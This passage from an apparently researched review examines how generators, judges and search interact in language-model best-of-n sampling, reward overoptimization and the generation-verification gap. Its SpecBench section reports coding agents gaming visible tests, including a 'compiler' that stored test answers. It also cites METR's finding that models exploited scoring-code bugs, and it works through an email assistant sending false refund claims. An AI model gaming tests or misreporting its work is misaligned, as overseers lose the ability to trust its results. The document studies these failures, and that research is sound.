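Much of the work since then uses process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. The search uses these scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. This makes search and scoring errors harder to separate, because a wrong score halfway through can cause the search to drop a solution that would have scored well at the end. Comparing final scores would misclassify this scoring error as a search error.

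*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided beam search with plain repeated sampling. It measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution was correct, so the final choice between solutions did not affect the results. Guided search had much higher coverage when each method produced one solution. When each produced 32, its coverage was roughly 5 to 30 percentage points lower than that of repeated sampling, depending on the judge and the problems.

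To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and checked whether any completion reached the correct answer. The judge in this analysis was a model trained to predict eventual success. In 77% to 89% of failures, the search had at some step held partial solutions that could still succeed, but dropped them all because the judge ranked them too low. In the rest, there was a step at which the generator had produced no partial solution that could still succeed.

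*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) found a similar weakness in one language model and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems. When the reward model chose among eight complete solutions (best-of-n sampling), average accuracy was 72.7%, although at least one of the eight was correct 79.8% of the time. The best tree search reached 71.9% and used more computation. The correlation between the reward model's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Tree search relies on those earlier scores, which best-of-n sampling can ignore.

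Ordinary tests of a process reward model can miss this problem, for much the same reason that an n-best list reveals little about search. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that these tests usually measure how well the model finds errors or ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones, not what happens when a search optimises solutions against the model's scores.

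Even where the judge's scores are at fault, a different search may cope with them better. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse what happens when scores contain random noise. Suppose that each dead end has a 5% chance of scoring above the one partial solution that could succeed. With 10 dead ends, the chance that at least one does so is 40%, and with 50 it is 92%. A search that always follows the highest score will therefore often follow a lucky dead end. (Best-of-n sampling has a related problem, known as reward overoptimization.)

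Joo and Klabjan changed only the rule for choosing which partial solutions to continue, and kept the same generator and judge. Their rule favours variety as well as high scores, so that one run of inflated scores does not crowd out the other candidates. It improved guided search by 17% to 35% on average. The failures that Yu and colleagues attributed to the judge may therefore be partly fixable by making the search rely less on the judge's scores, although a better judge would also help.

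### Changing the search when coding agents game their tests

Most of these studies measure accuracy, but *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) varied the search in a study of misbehaviour. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The paper treats the difference between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a metric without achieving its purpose.

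Three search strategies determined which version of the program an agent would work on next. One explored a tree of versions, one revised the latest version, and one kept track of the best version so far. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three. With OpenAI's Codex, the gap was largest when the search kept the best version so far. With OpenCode, an open-source agent, it was largest under tree search. Giving the agents more steps did not reliably shrink the gap, and the worst cases often grew worse.

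The gap remained after every change to the search, so the most likely cause is the score, which came from the visible tests throughout. But the gap also includes honest failures, because an agent that tries and fails to make the features work together produces the same result as one that games the tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits either explanation. The clearest case of gaming was a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. Guiding the search with the hidden tests, which were used only for evaluation, would show more directly how much of the gap the visible tests cause.

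## What does best-of-n sampling show about the generator and the judge?

The search procedure in best-of-n sampling is fixed except for n, so changing n changes only the amount of search. A researcher can also replace the judge without changing the generator. These two properties make best-of-n the cleanest setting for oracle substitution.

Reusing stored drafts reduces the cost of the experiment further. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems, then ran three selection methods over the same solutions, so any difference in the results had to come from the selection. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) points out that generating answers costs more than labelling them when the aim is to measure performance over a range of n, so reusing drafts saves most of the cost.

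A stored pool also gives results for smaller values of n. Suppose a pool of 100 drafts contains 5 acceptable ones. Counting all the ways to pick 16 drafts from the pool shows that 59% of the picks include at least one acceptable draft. (Treating each draft as having a 5% chance of being acceptable would give 56%, which is slightly too low on average.) For a real judge, the researcher ranks the pool by score. In a pool of N drafts, the one ranked i-th from the bottom wins a random pick of n when the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 drafts below it. Its chance of winning is therefore

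(i − 1 choose n − 1) / (N choose n).

To test another judge, the researcher only has to rank the pool again. The estimates get noisier as n approaches N, because the possible subsets of size n overlap more.

### Coverage and the selection gap

Let p be the chance that a single draft is acceptable. If the draws are independent, all n drafts are unacceptable with probability (1 − p)^n, so coverage, the success rate with an oracle as judge, is

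1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose p is 0.05 for every prompt and n is 64, which gives coverage of 96.2%. Suppose also that the real judge accepts 90% of acceptable drafts and 10% of unacceptable ones, and that the system keeps drawing until the judge accepts a draft. Of every 1,000 drafts, 50 are acceptable, and the judge accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 unacceptable drafts. Only 45 of the 140 accepted drafts are acceptable, so the system succeeds 32.1% of the time, however many drafts it draws. The selection gap, coverage minus actual success, is 64 percentage points.

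Replacing the judge with an oracle would close this gap, but improving the generator would do nearly as well. If p rises to 0.5 and the judge stays the same, then out of every 1,000 drafts the judge accepts 450 good ones and 50 bad ones, so the system succeeds 90% of the time.

| Chance that a draft is acceptable | Judge | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Real | 32.1% |
| 5% | Oracle, 64 drafts | 96.2% |
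| 50% | Real | 90.0% |
| 50% | Oracle, 64 drafts | Over 99.9% |

The judge substitution removes 94% of the failures, and the generator substitution removes 85%. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would probably blame whichever part they had replaced. The separate gains add up to 122 points, but the two repairs together gain only 68, an interaction of −54 points. For most of the failures, either repair is enough on its own.

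Writing the calculation in odds shows why. With true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f, the odds that an accepted draft is acceptable are

(p / (1 − p)) × (t / f).

The first factor depends on the generator and the second on the judge. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies the first factor by 19, and cutting the judge's false-positive rate from 10% to about 0.5% multiplies the second by 19. Either change raises success to 90%. Measuring the original system's success rate could not distinguish the generator's weakness from the judge's.

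A judge's false positives can also go unnoticed when n is small. Iyengar compares a real judge with one that has the same true-positive rate but never accepts a bad draft, and proves that the real judge's success rate is lower by at most n × f, where f is its false-positive rate. With a rate of 0.1% and 16 drafts, the difference is at most 1.6 percentage points. With thousands of drafts, the same judge may be what limits the system.

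### Large selection gaps in practice

On 128 problems from the MATH mathematics dataset, Brown and colleagues found that coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. To choose a final answer, they tried taking the most common one, taking the one a reward model scored highest, and holding a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range, so its selection gap grew from 42 to 57 percentage points.

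The results were much better where a program could check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts, counting a bug as fixed if at least one attempt passed the tests. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. These experiments measured accuracy rather than misbehaviour.

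Brown and colleagues checked whether high coverage could come from lucky guesses, which no judge could recognise by reading the reasoning. They read 105 solutions with correct final answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reasoning was sound in 96 of them, so in most cases a good judge would have had valid grounds for choosing those answers. On the hardest problems, it was sound in 11 of 15.

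Three of the other four solutions matched a wrong official answer to one problem. That problem was the only one in the GSM8K sample for which a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, never gave the "correct" answer in 10,000 attempts. A researcher following the decision rule would have recorded a generation failure, although the oracle was at fault. Software tests can be unreliable too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program.

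In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl and colleagues examined what happens when tests let bad programs through. They used the original tests from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the judge, and much longer sets of tests as the ground truth. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also rounded 2.5 down to 2, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

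Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the longer tests. For some models, a program that had passed was still less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could make up the difference. The odds formula predicts much the same pattern even if the tests let through the same share of bad programs from every model, because when fewer of a model's programs are correct, a larger share of those that pass will be wrong. The pattern could therefore arise without the explanation Stroebl and colleagues suggest, which is that weaker models write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests.

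They also found that a program that passes the tests on a later attempt is more likely to be wrong. They explain this with a simple model, using values estimated from Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy and the generator solves them 87% of the time, while the rest are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. If the first program passes, it is correct with probability 84%. This probability falls to 58% if the second program is the first to pass, and to 42% if the third is. A failed attempt is evidence that the task is hard, and on hard tasks a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong.

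If releasing a wrong program does as much harm as releasing a correct one does good, the system in this example should give up after two attempts. When the harm was ten times as large, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every model studied.

### When more drafts make the result worse

In all of these examples, the judge generally prefers good outputs. Now suppose that 1% of the email assistant's drafts falsely tell the customer that a refund has gone out, and that the reward model always ranks such a draft first. The assistant then sends a false message whenever at least one of the n drafts contains this claim, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n. That is 15% of the time with 16 drafts, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500.

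The language model gets this right 99% of the time, but the assistant usually gets it wrong when it draws 100 drafts. An oracle judge would fix the failure, as would a language model that never wrote the false message. Drawing a single draft would reduce the failure rate to 1%. A larger search makes this system worse, though it might help one with a weak generator.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula that covers this case and every other behaviour under best-of-n. Their subject is sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the formula is general. Let g(y) measure some behaviour in a draft y, such as 1 if it contains a falsehood and 0 if it does not. Let U(y) be the draft's reward quantile, which is the chance that a fresh draft from the same generator scores no higher. Then

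average g under best-of-n − average g for a single draft = n × Cov(g, U^(n−1)).

Cov is the covariance over single drafts from the generator. It is positive when drafts that show the behaviour tend to have larger values of U^(n−1).

The formula follows from the probability that a draft y wins, which is U(y)^(n−1) because the other n − 1 drafts must all score no higher. Any of the n drafts could win, so the average of g under best-of-n is n times the average of g × U^(n−1). Setting g to 1 for every draft shows that n times the average of U^(n−1) is 1. The average of g for a single draft therefore equals n × (average g) × (average U^(n−1)), and subtracting this from the best-of-n average leaves n times the covariance of g and U^(n−1). The proof assumes that no two drafts have the same score. A judge that only accepts or rejects produces many ties, but the formula still works if the system breaks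 them at random and U accounts for the tie-breaking.

The power n − 1 explains why rare outputs can matter so much. With 100 drafts, a draft at the 99th percentile of the judge's ranking has a weight of 0.99^99, or 0.37. At the 95th percentile the weight is 0.006, and at the median it is practically zero, so the result depends almost entirely on which drafts the judge ranks at the very top.

A judge can therefore give a behaviour low scores on average and still select for it. Suppose 10% of drafts contain a falsehood. Nine in ten of these are at the very bottom of the reward model's ranking, and the rest are at the very top. The average falsehood ranks at the 14th percentile, so an ordinary test would probably show that the reward model penalises falsehoods heavily. When the reward model selects the best of two drafts, the share of replies containing a falsehood falls from 10% to 2.8%. With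 100 drafts, it rises to 63%.

The formula also shows why it is hard to say how much each part contributes to the misbehaviour. The generator determines which drafts occur, the judge determines their quantiles, and the search sets n. The formula combines all three in a single product, which can't be split into a separate share for each. If the generator always or never shows the behaviour, the covariance is zero and no judge can change the result.

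Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the generator to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. Their formula replaces the weight U^(n−1) with e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Real training only approximates the result this formula describes, whereas the best-of-n formula describes its procedure exactly.

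### A simpler model based on correlation

Researchers often summarise a judge by its correlation with the truth. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out what this implies for best-of-n if the judge's score P and the true quality G both follow a standard bell curve and have correlation ρ. True quality can then be written as

G = ρP + noise,

where the noise is independent of the score. Since the system selects on the score alone, the noise in the winning draft averages zero. The average true quality of the winner is therefore ρ times the average highest score among n drafts. With 16 drafts, a perfect judge would return an answer 1.77 standard deviations above the generator's average, and a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would return one only 0.88 above it.

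Extra drafts make up for a weak judge very slowly, because the highest score grows roughly with the square root of log n. For large n, a judge with correlation ρ needs about n^(1/ρ²) drafts to match a perfect judge with n drafts. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives n⁴, so the weaker judge would need 65,536 drafts to match a perfect judge with 16. But the formula overestimates the number of drafts needed when n is this small, by as much as a factor of 24 in Reddy M and Karmakar's tests.

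The model also predicted poorly when its assumptions did not hold. In an artificial programming task, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32% of a perfect judge's result at 4,096 drafts, well below the predicted half. Language models judging real programs had a correlation of only about 0.12 but achieved 74% of a perfect judge's result with 32 drafts, because they picked out the best programs well even though their scores tracked quality poorly overall. When Reddy M and Karmakar used the correlation between ranks instead of scores, the median error fell to about 4%, since best-of-n depends only on how the judge ranks the drafts.

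A more serious limit is that, in this model, more drafts always help if the correlation is positive. Reddy M and Karmakar found that results can decline with more drafts in a smaller task, where each program was a sequence of four arithmetic operations. They compared a judge that ran the programs with one that had learned to score them from surface features, such as which operations appeared next to each other. A single random program was right on 7.9% of its test cases on average. With 2,048 candidates, the judge that ran the programs picked ones that were right on 83.1%. The learned judge's picks did best with about 512 candidates and had fallen to 10.4% by 2,048, although the scores it gave them kept rising. In a version with about ten billion possible programs, the learned judge's results levelled off instead of falling.

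They also tried to get a language model to write programs that would fool a language-model judge, but this did not raise the judge's scores. Yet selecting from honestly written programs produced large gaps between the judge's scores and the test results. So a high score for a bad output is not evidence that the generator was trying to deceive the judge.

### Gold reward models

The decline was already known from earlier work on human preferences. Measuring it with people would have required very many ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained and tested smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then selected the answers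 that the smaller models scored highest and measured their gold reward. The smaller models' scores are called proxy rewards.

As selection became stronger, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. To measure the strength of selection they used KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of returned answers has moved from the generator's own. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

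KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.8 for 16 drafts, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that the gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy model. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly that rate falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

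The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. A system that did best at d = 2, or about 150 drafts, would need about 24 million drafts to become as bad as a single draft. A system can therefore be well past its best n and still do better than it would without a judge, so comparing it only with a single draft would not reveal the overoptimization.

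Gao and colleagues also varied the generator and the judge separately. Larger proxy reward models, which served as judges, led to higher gold rewards. A generator with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection. But the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both generators, as was the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked. This suggests that overoptimization depended mainly on the judge, although the comparison covered only two generator sizes.

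Changing the search method had a less clear effect. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or decline, so the same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the results looked much more alike.

They suggest two reasons why the proxy and gold rewards diverge. Random noise in the proxy makes the gold reward rise more slowly, as in the correlation model. They think the decline in the gold reward comes mostly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

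The experiment defines the gold reward as the oracle, so it cannot reveal disagreements between the gold model and the people it replaces. The gold and proxy models were also closely related, so they may have shared mistakes that a human would have noticed. Because the gold reward measures overall preference, a fall in it could mean that the answers became false, sycophantic or just too long.

Later studies used other oracles. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance grew roughly with the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever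 was smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Under this formula, performance levels off beyond a certain n, and more drafts bring little further gain unless the judge also has more training data, whereas Gao and colleagues' formula describes a decline.

### Changing only the selection rule

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the judge has often overrated the highest-scoring draft. They define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward keeps rising.

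They also present a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. The theorem needs some further condition, because true reward can turn twice. Suppose the acceptable drafts are those in the bottom half of the judge's ranking and those between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The success rate is then 59% with one draft, 42% with two, 70% with 20 and 37% with 100. A researcher who sees true reward rise and then fall therefore can't assume that no larger n would do better. It is safer to measure the whole range of n, which is easy with stored drafts.

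HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the threshold, needs drafts with both proxy and true scores, so it still depends on an oracle. It can set n or tune a softer selection rule that makes high-scoring drafts more likely, but not certain, to be selected. In their experiments, this kind of hedging avoided the decline and gave better results than ordinary best-of-n.

Other methods allow for the possibility that high scores are wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) keeps the reward model unchanged and replaces best-of-n with a more pessimistic rule for accepting drafts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also keeps the reward model unchanged and relies on pessimism. Its review of earlier work notes that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

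These methods change neither the generator nor the judge. If one of them fixes a failure, a researcher could reasonably attribute the failure to the search, even though a better judge might have fixed it too. Theory also suggests that the generator and the judge can share responsibility for a failure. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) finds that the loss from using an imperfect judge depends jointly on the generator's coverage and the judge's trade-off between true and false positives.

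A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, likewise attributes reward hacking to an interaction between the score and the optimisation. The score captures only part of what people want, and strong optimisation finds the cases where the two differ. The survey adds a third cause: the generator and the judge adapt to each other during training and may come to share blind spots. Best-of-n experiments cannot detect this, because selection does not train the generator or the judge.

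## How is the gap between generating and verifying measured?

In best-of-n experiments, the generator and the judge are usually different models. A researcher can also use one model for both jobs and test whether it detects faults in its own outputs. If it does, lack of knowledge can't explain those faults. Suppose the email assistant's language model writes to a customer that a refund has gone out. The same model, given that message and the order record, correctly classifies the message as false. If it also had the record when it wrote the message, it had the information to write an honest one, so something else must have caused the false claim, such as training that rewarded reassuring replies.

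*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes AI systems that got impossibly high scores on the group's tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. When asked, the models disavowed such cheating and showed they understood that users did not want it. METR therefore thinks the models are misaligned with users' goals rather than confused about them. However, most research on the gap between generating and verifying measures correctness or quality, not misbehaviour.

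Models can generally be expected to judge better than they write, because writing a good answer means finding one among a vast number of possible answers, while judging means examining only one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training models for tasks without a clear right answer, points out that any verifier can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one. The gap between the two is then the computation the search requires. Whether a program can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question, a central question in the theory of computation.

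*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational, factual and aesthetic gaps. An example of a computational gap is a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. An example of a factual gap is that people often recognise a name on a list that they could not recall. The gap is aesthetic when people can admire Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it.

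### Answers, verdicts and critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared three abilities: writing an answer, telling whether an answer has flaws, and explaining a flaw to a person. They fine-tuned five language models of different strengths, each on all three tasks together, so that any knowledge available to a model when it wrote an answer should also be available when it judged one.

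Generation, discrimination and critique are each scored by the quality of the answers they lead to, which puts them on one scale. The generation score is the average quality of a single answer. For the discrimination score, the model generates several answers, estimates how likely each is to have a flaw, and returns the one with the lowest estimate. For the critique score, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the least serious flaw is selected. The main results use two answers per question.

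The differences between these scores are the generator-discriminator-critique gaps. If the discriminator's score is above the generator's, the model can recognise some of its own poor answers. If the critique score is above the generator's, the model's explanations can help a person pick better answers. If the discriminator's score is above the critique score, the model seems to detect flaws that it does not put into words.

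A discriminator can give many correct verdicts just by recognising which questions are hard. Testing how well it chooses between two answers to the same question avoids this problem, because knowing that the question is hard does not help it choose.

The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and people judged the summaries. Four artificial tasks had answers that a program could check: adding six-digit numbers, putting words in alphabetical order, answering reading-comprehension questions, and 3-SAT, which means choosing true or false for each variable so that every part of a logical formula holds. The discriminator and the critiques each gave better results than a single answer, except where a model could not do the task at all.

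On summaries and 3-SAT, the discriminator beat the critiques. For summaries, its lead stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that even large models have relevant knowledge they do not articulate. But they also mention a less worrying explanation, that a discriminator may respond to writing style. If it has learned that some labellers' summaries tend to have flaws, it can mark down similar ones without detecting any flaw.

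The human judgments of summaries were also an imperfect standard. People found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries without help, and in 78% when they could see the model's critiques. Some summaries contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, which people found 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the critiques.

On the other three artificial tasks, the critiques beat the discriminator, probably because a person or program checks the critiques but not the discriminator's verdicts. That is more likely than the models being able to explain more flaws than they can detect. The model has to name a flaw even in a perfect answer, and the checker rejects any false claims. A model that guesses which digit of a sum is wrong will sometimes be right, and the checker will confirm it. In effect, the critique measure replaces part of the judge with an oracle, so its score is not strictly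 comparable with the discriminator's.

A fairer comparison would let the model assess its own critiques. Saunders and colleagues tried this on summaries and got results about as good as with human checking, although the data were noisy. They suspect the same change would put the discriminator ahead on the three artificial tasks, but they did not test this.

### The gain from filtering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave a formal definition that covers any pair of generator and verifier. Let J(G) be the average quality of generator G's outputs. Verifier V scores each output, and a function w turns the score into a weight. The reweighted generator, G_V, produces output y for prompt x with a probability proportional to

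G(y | x) × w(V(x, y)).

The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement in average quality:

gap(G, V) = J(G_V) − J(G).

In most of their experiments, w is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for all others, so the verifier simply filters out low-scoring outputs. If outputs are either right or wrong, the gap on a single prompt then has a simple form. With p for the chance that an output is right, and t and f for the verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates, it is

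p(1 − p)(t − f) / s,

where s = tp + f(1 − p) is the share of outputs that the verifier accepts. The gap is zero if the verifier accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. It is also zero if the generator is always right or always wrong.

A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, no matter how good its verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room for improvement and then averages over prompts. In an invented example, a verifier filters the email assistant's drafts for one message and accepts 90% of the acceptable ones.

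| Acceptable drafts | Bad drafts that the verifier accepts | Acceptable after filtering | Gap in percentage points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 77.1% | 17.1 | 43% |
| 90% | 40% | 95.3% | 5.3 | 53% |
| 90% | 80% | 91.0% | 1.0 | 10% |

Improving the generator from 60% to 90% cuts the gap by more than two-thirds because there are fewer bad drafts to remove, even though the verifier's error rates stay the same. The relative gap rises slightly. It falls only when the bad drafts also become harder to catch.

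### Crossing generators with verifiers

Song and colleagues first had models verify their own answers to mathematics problems. They used base models, which are trained only to predict text, and drew 128 answers per problem. They report that the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B, under nearly every method of verification, although these models solved some of the problems. They suggest that verifying requires some minimum ability to reason and follow instructions. The result for small models is not entirely firm, because the same paper also reports a gap of 3.4 points for Qwen-2 0.5B when the verification score is the probability the model assigns to the word "Correct".

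With some verification methods, such as reasoning about an answer and then scoring it from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. When Qwen-2 models kept only answers that passed three different checks, the gap was 7.6 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.7 points for the 72-billion-parameter model.

When a model verifies its own answers, making it larger changes both the generator and the verifier. To separate the two roles, Song and colleagues paired generators and verifiers of different sizes within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. With the other model held fixed, the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator. They say it shrank because a larger model's errors are harder to detect. But these are absolute gaps, which would shrink anyway as the generator leaves fewer errors to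 remove.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured verifiers' error rates directly. They used 15 models both as generators and as verifiers, on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. To compare generators fairly on their errors, they kept only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. Verifiers accepted most correct answers, whichever model wrote them. But when Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

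By the odds formula for best-of-n sampling, passing this verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by at most 3.1 if it came from the weaker generator and at most 1.2 if it came from the stronger one, so the check is almost useless for the stronger generator's answers.

Zhou and colleagues found that weak models make more surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Wrong answer keys may also explain some of the difference. If the official answer is wrong, a strong generator's correct solution counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it counts as fooled.

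Problem difficulty had a separate effect. Verifiers rejected more correct answers on harder problems, often because they solved the problem themselves for comparison and got it wrong. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of wrongful rejections on hard problems.

A strong verifier can make up for much of a generator's weakness. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B outscored Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

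A complete grid can also show whether a verifier is lenient towards every model's answers or especially lenient towards its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, gives verifiers only wrong answers and hides which model wrote them. It then estimates the effect of self-verification after adjusting for each verifier's general leniency and for how convincing each generator's errors are.

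### How the gap closes

Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models filter their own answers to school mathematics problems, trained them on the answers that passed, and repeated the process. The gap between generating and verifying fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

The models still made mistakes at that point, but filtering no longer removed them. Coverage had risen when a model got only a few tries at a problem and fallen when it got many, perhaps because the models had rejected rare correct answers and converged on wrong ones. If so, errors of judgment had caused errors of generation, and a researcher who tested only the final model could wrongly blame the generator.

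Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found another way for the gap to close. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Models gained least from verifying their own answers. Among models that had gone through further training, the better a model was at solving problems, the more of its own wrong answers it accepted. Training two families of Qwen models to reason made them better at solving problems but reduced their gain from self-verification.

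This seems to conflict with the growth that Song and colleagues found, but they tested older base models. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check would then turn up few errors, so a small gap can mean either that a model can't recognise its errors or that it has already corrected the ones it can recognise.

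### Gaps that depend on the task

Sudoku is a standard example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve, but Song and colleagues found that only the largest models gained anything from checking their own solutions to four-by-four puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles on an average try, and filtering its solutions by its own checks raised this by 17 percentage points. A model may not have learned to carry out a check that is mathematically easy, and the smaller models had probably seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but little checked sudoku.

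On trivia questions, the same researchers found almost no gap at any model size. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and filtering its own answers changed this by less than one percentage point. They argue that a model has either learned a fact or not, so checking adds little.

Davidson and colleagues controlled how often a model saw each fact and reached a different conclusion. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a non-existent disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. As training went on, they asked the models to supply the answer, to confirm the right answer and to reject a wrong one. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could state it, and with enough training the gap usually closed. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the original ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more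 slowly.

The researchers also replaced the answers to some factual questions and trained the models on the new answers. The models then gave the new answers but still accepted the old ones as well. A model's recognising an answer as true is therefore weak evidence that it would reject a competing one.

Davidson and colleagues could not inspect the training data of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, so they compared topics that people write about more or less often. The models could neither generate nor verify little-covered facts, such as old lottery numbers. They could do both for well-covered facts, such as recent S&P 500 closing prices. For facts with coverage between these extremes, they were better at verifying than generating. Coverage is only a rough guide to what was in the training data, but the pattern matches the controlled experiment.

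When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it were equally good at rejecting its own wrong answers, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. That is probably too optimistic, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores, whereas a model already judges its own wrong answers plausible. This difference may also explain why Song and colleagues, who used the models' own answers, found almost no gap on trivia.

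A gap on facts may also be innocent, since a model that states a falsehood and then recognises the truth may have seen the fact too few times in training to recall it.

### Combining weak verifiers

A better judge can reveal a gap that does not show up when a model checks its own answers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) built Weaver, which combines up to 33 reward models and language-model judges. These verifiers differ widely in accuracy, so a simple average gives the poor ones too much influence. Measuring each verifier's accuracy would normally require many labelled answers.

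Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It turns each score into a vote to accept or reject. If two verifiers make their errors independently, the rate at which both accept an answer depends only on their error rates and on the share of answers that are correct. Dozens of verifiers form hundreds of pairs, and Weaver looks for the error rates that best fit all the pairs. Labels for 1% of the questions are enough to estimate the share of correct answers. Weaver then gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers. Verifiers that share errors break the assumption of independence, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding more of them brought diminishing returns.

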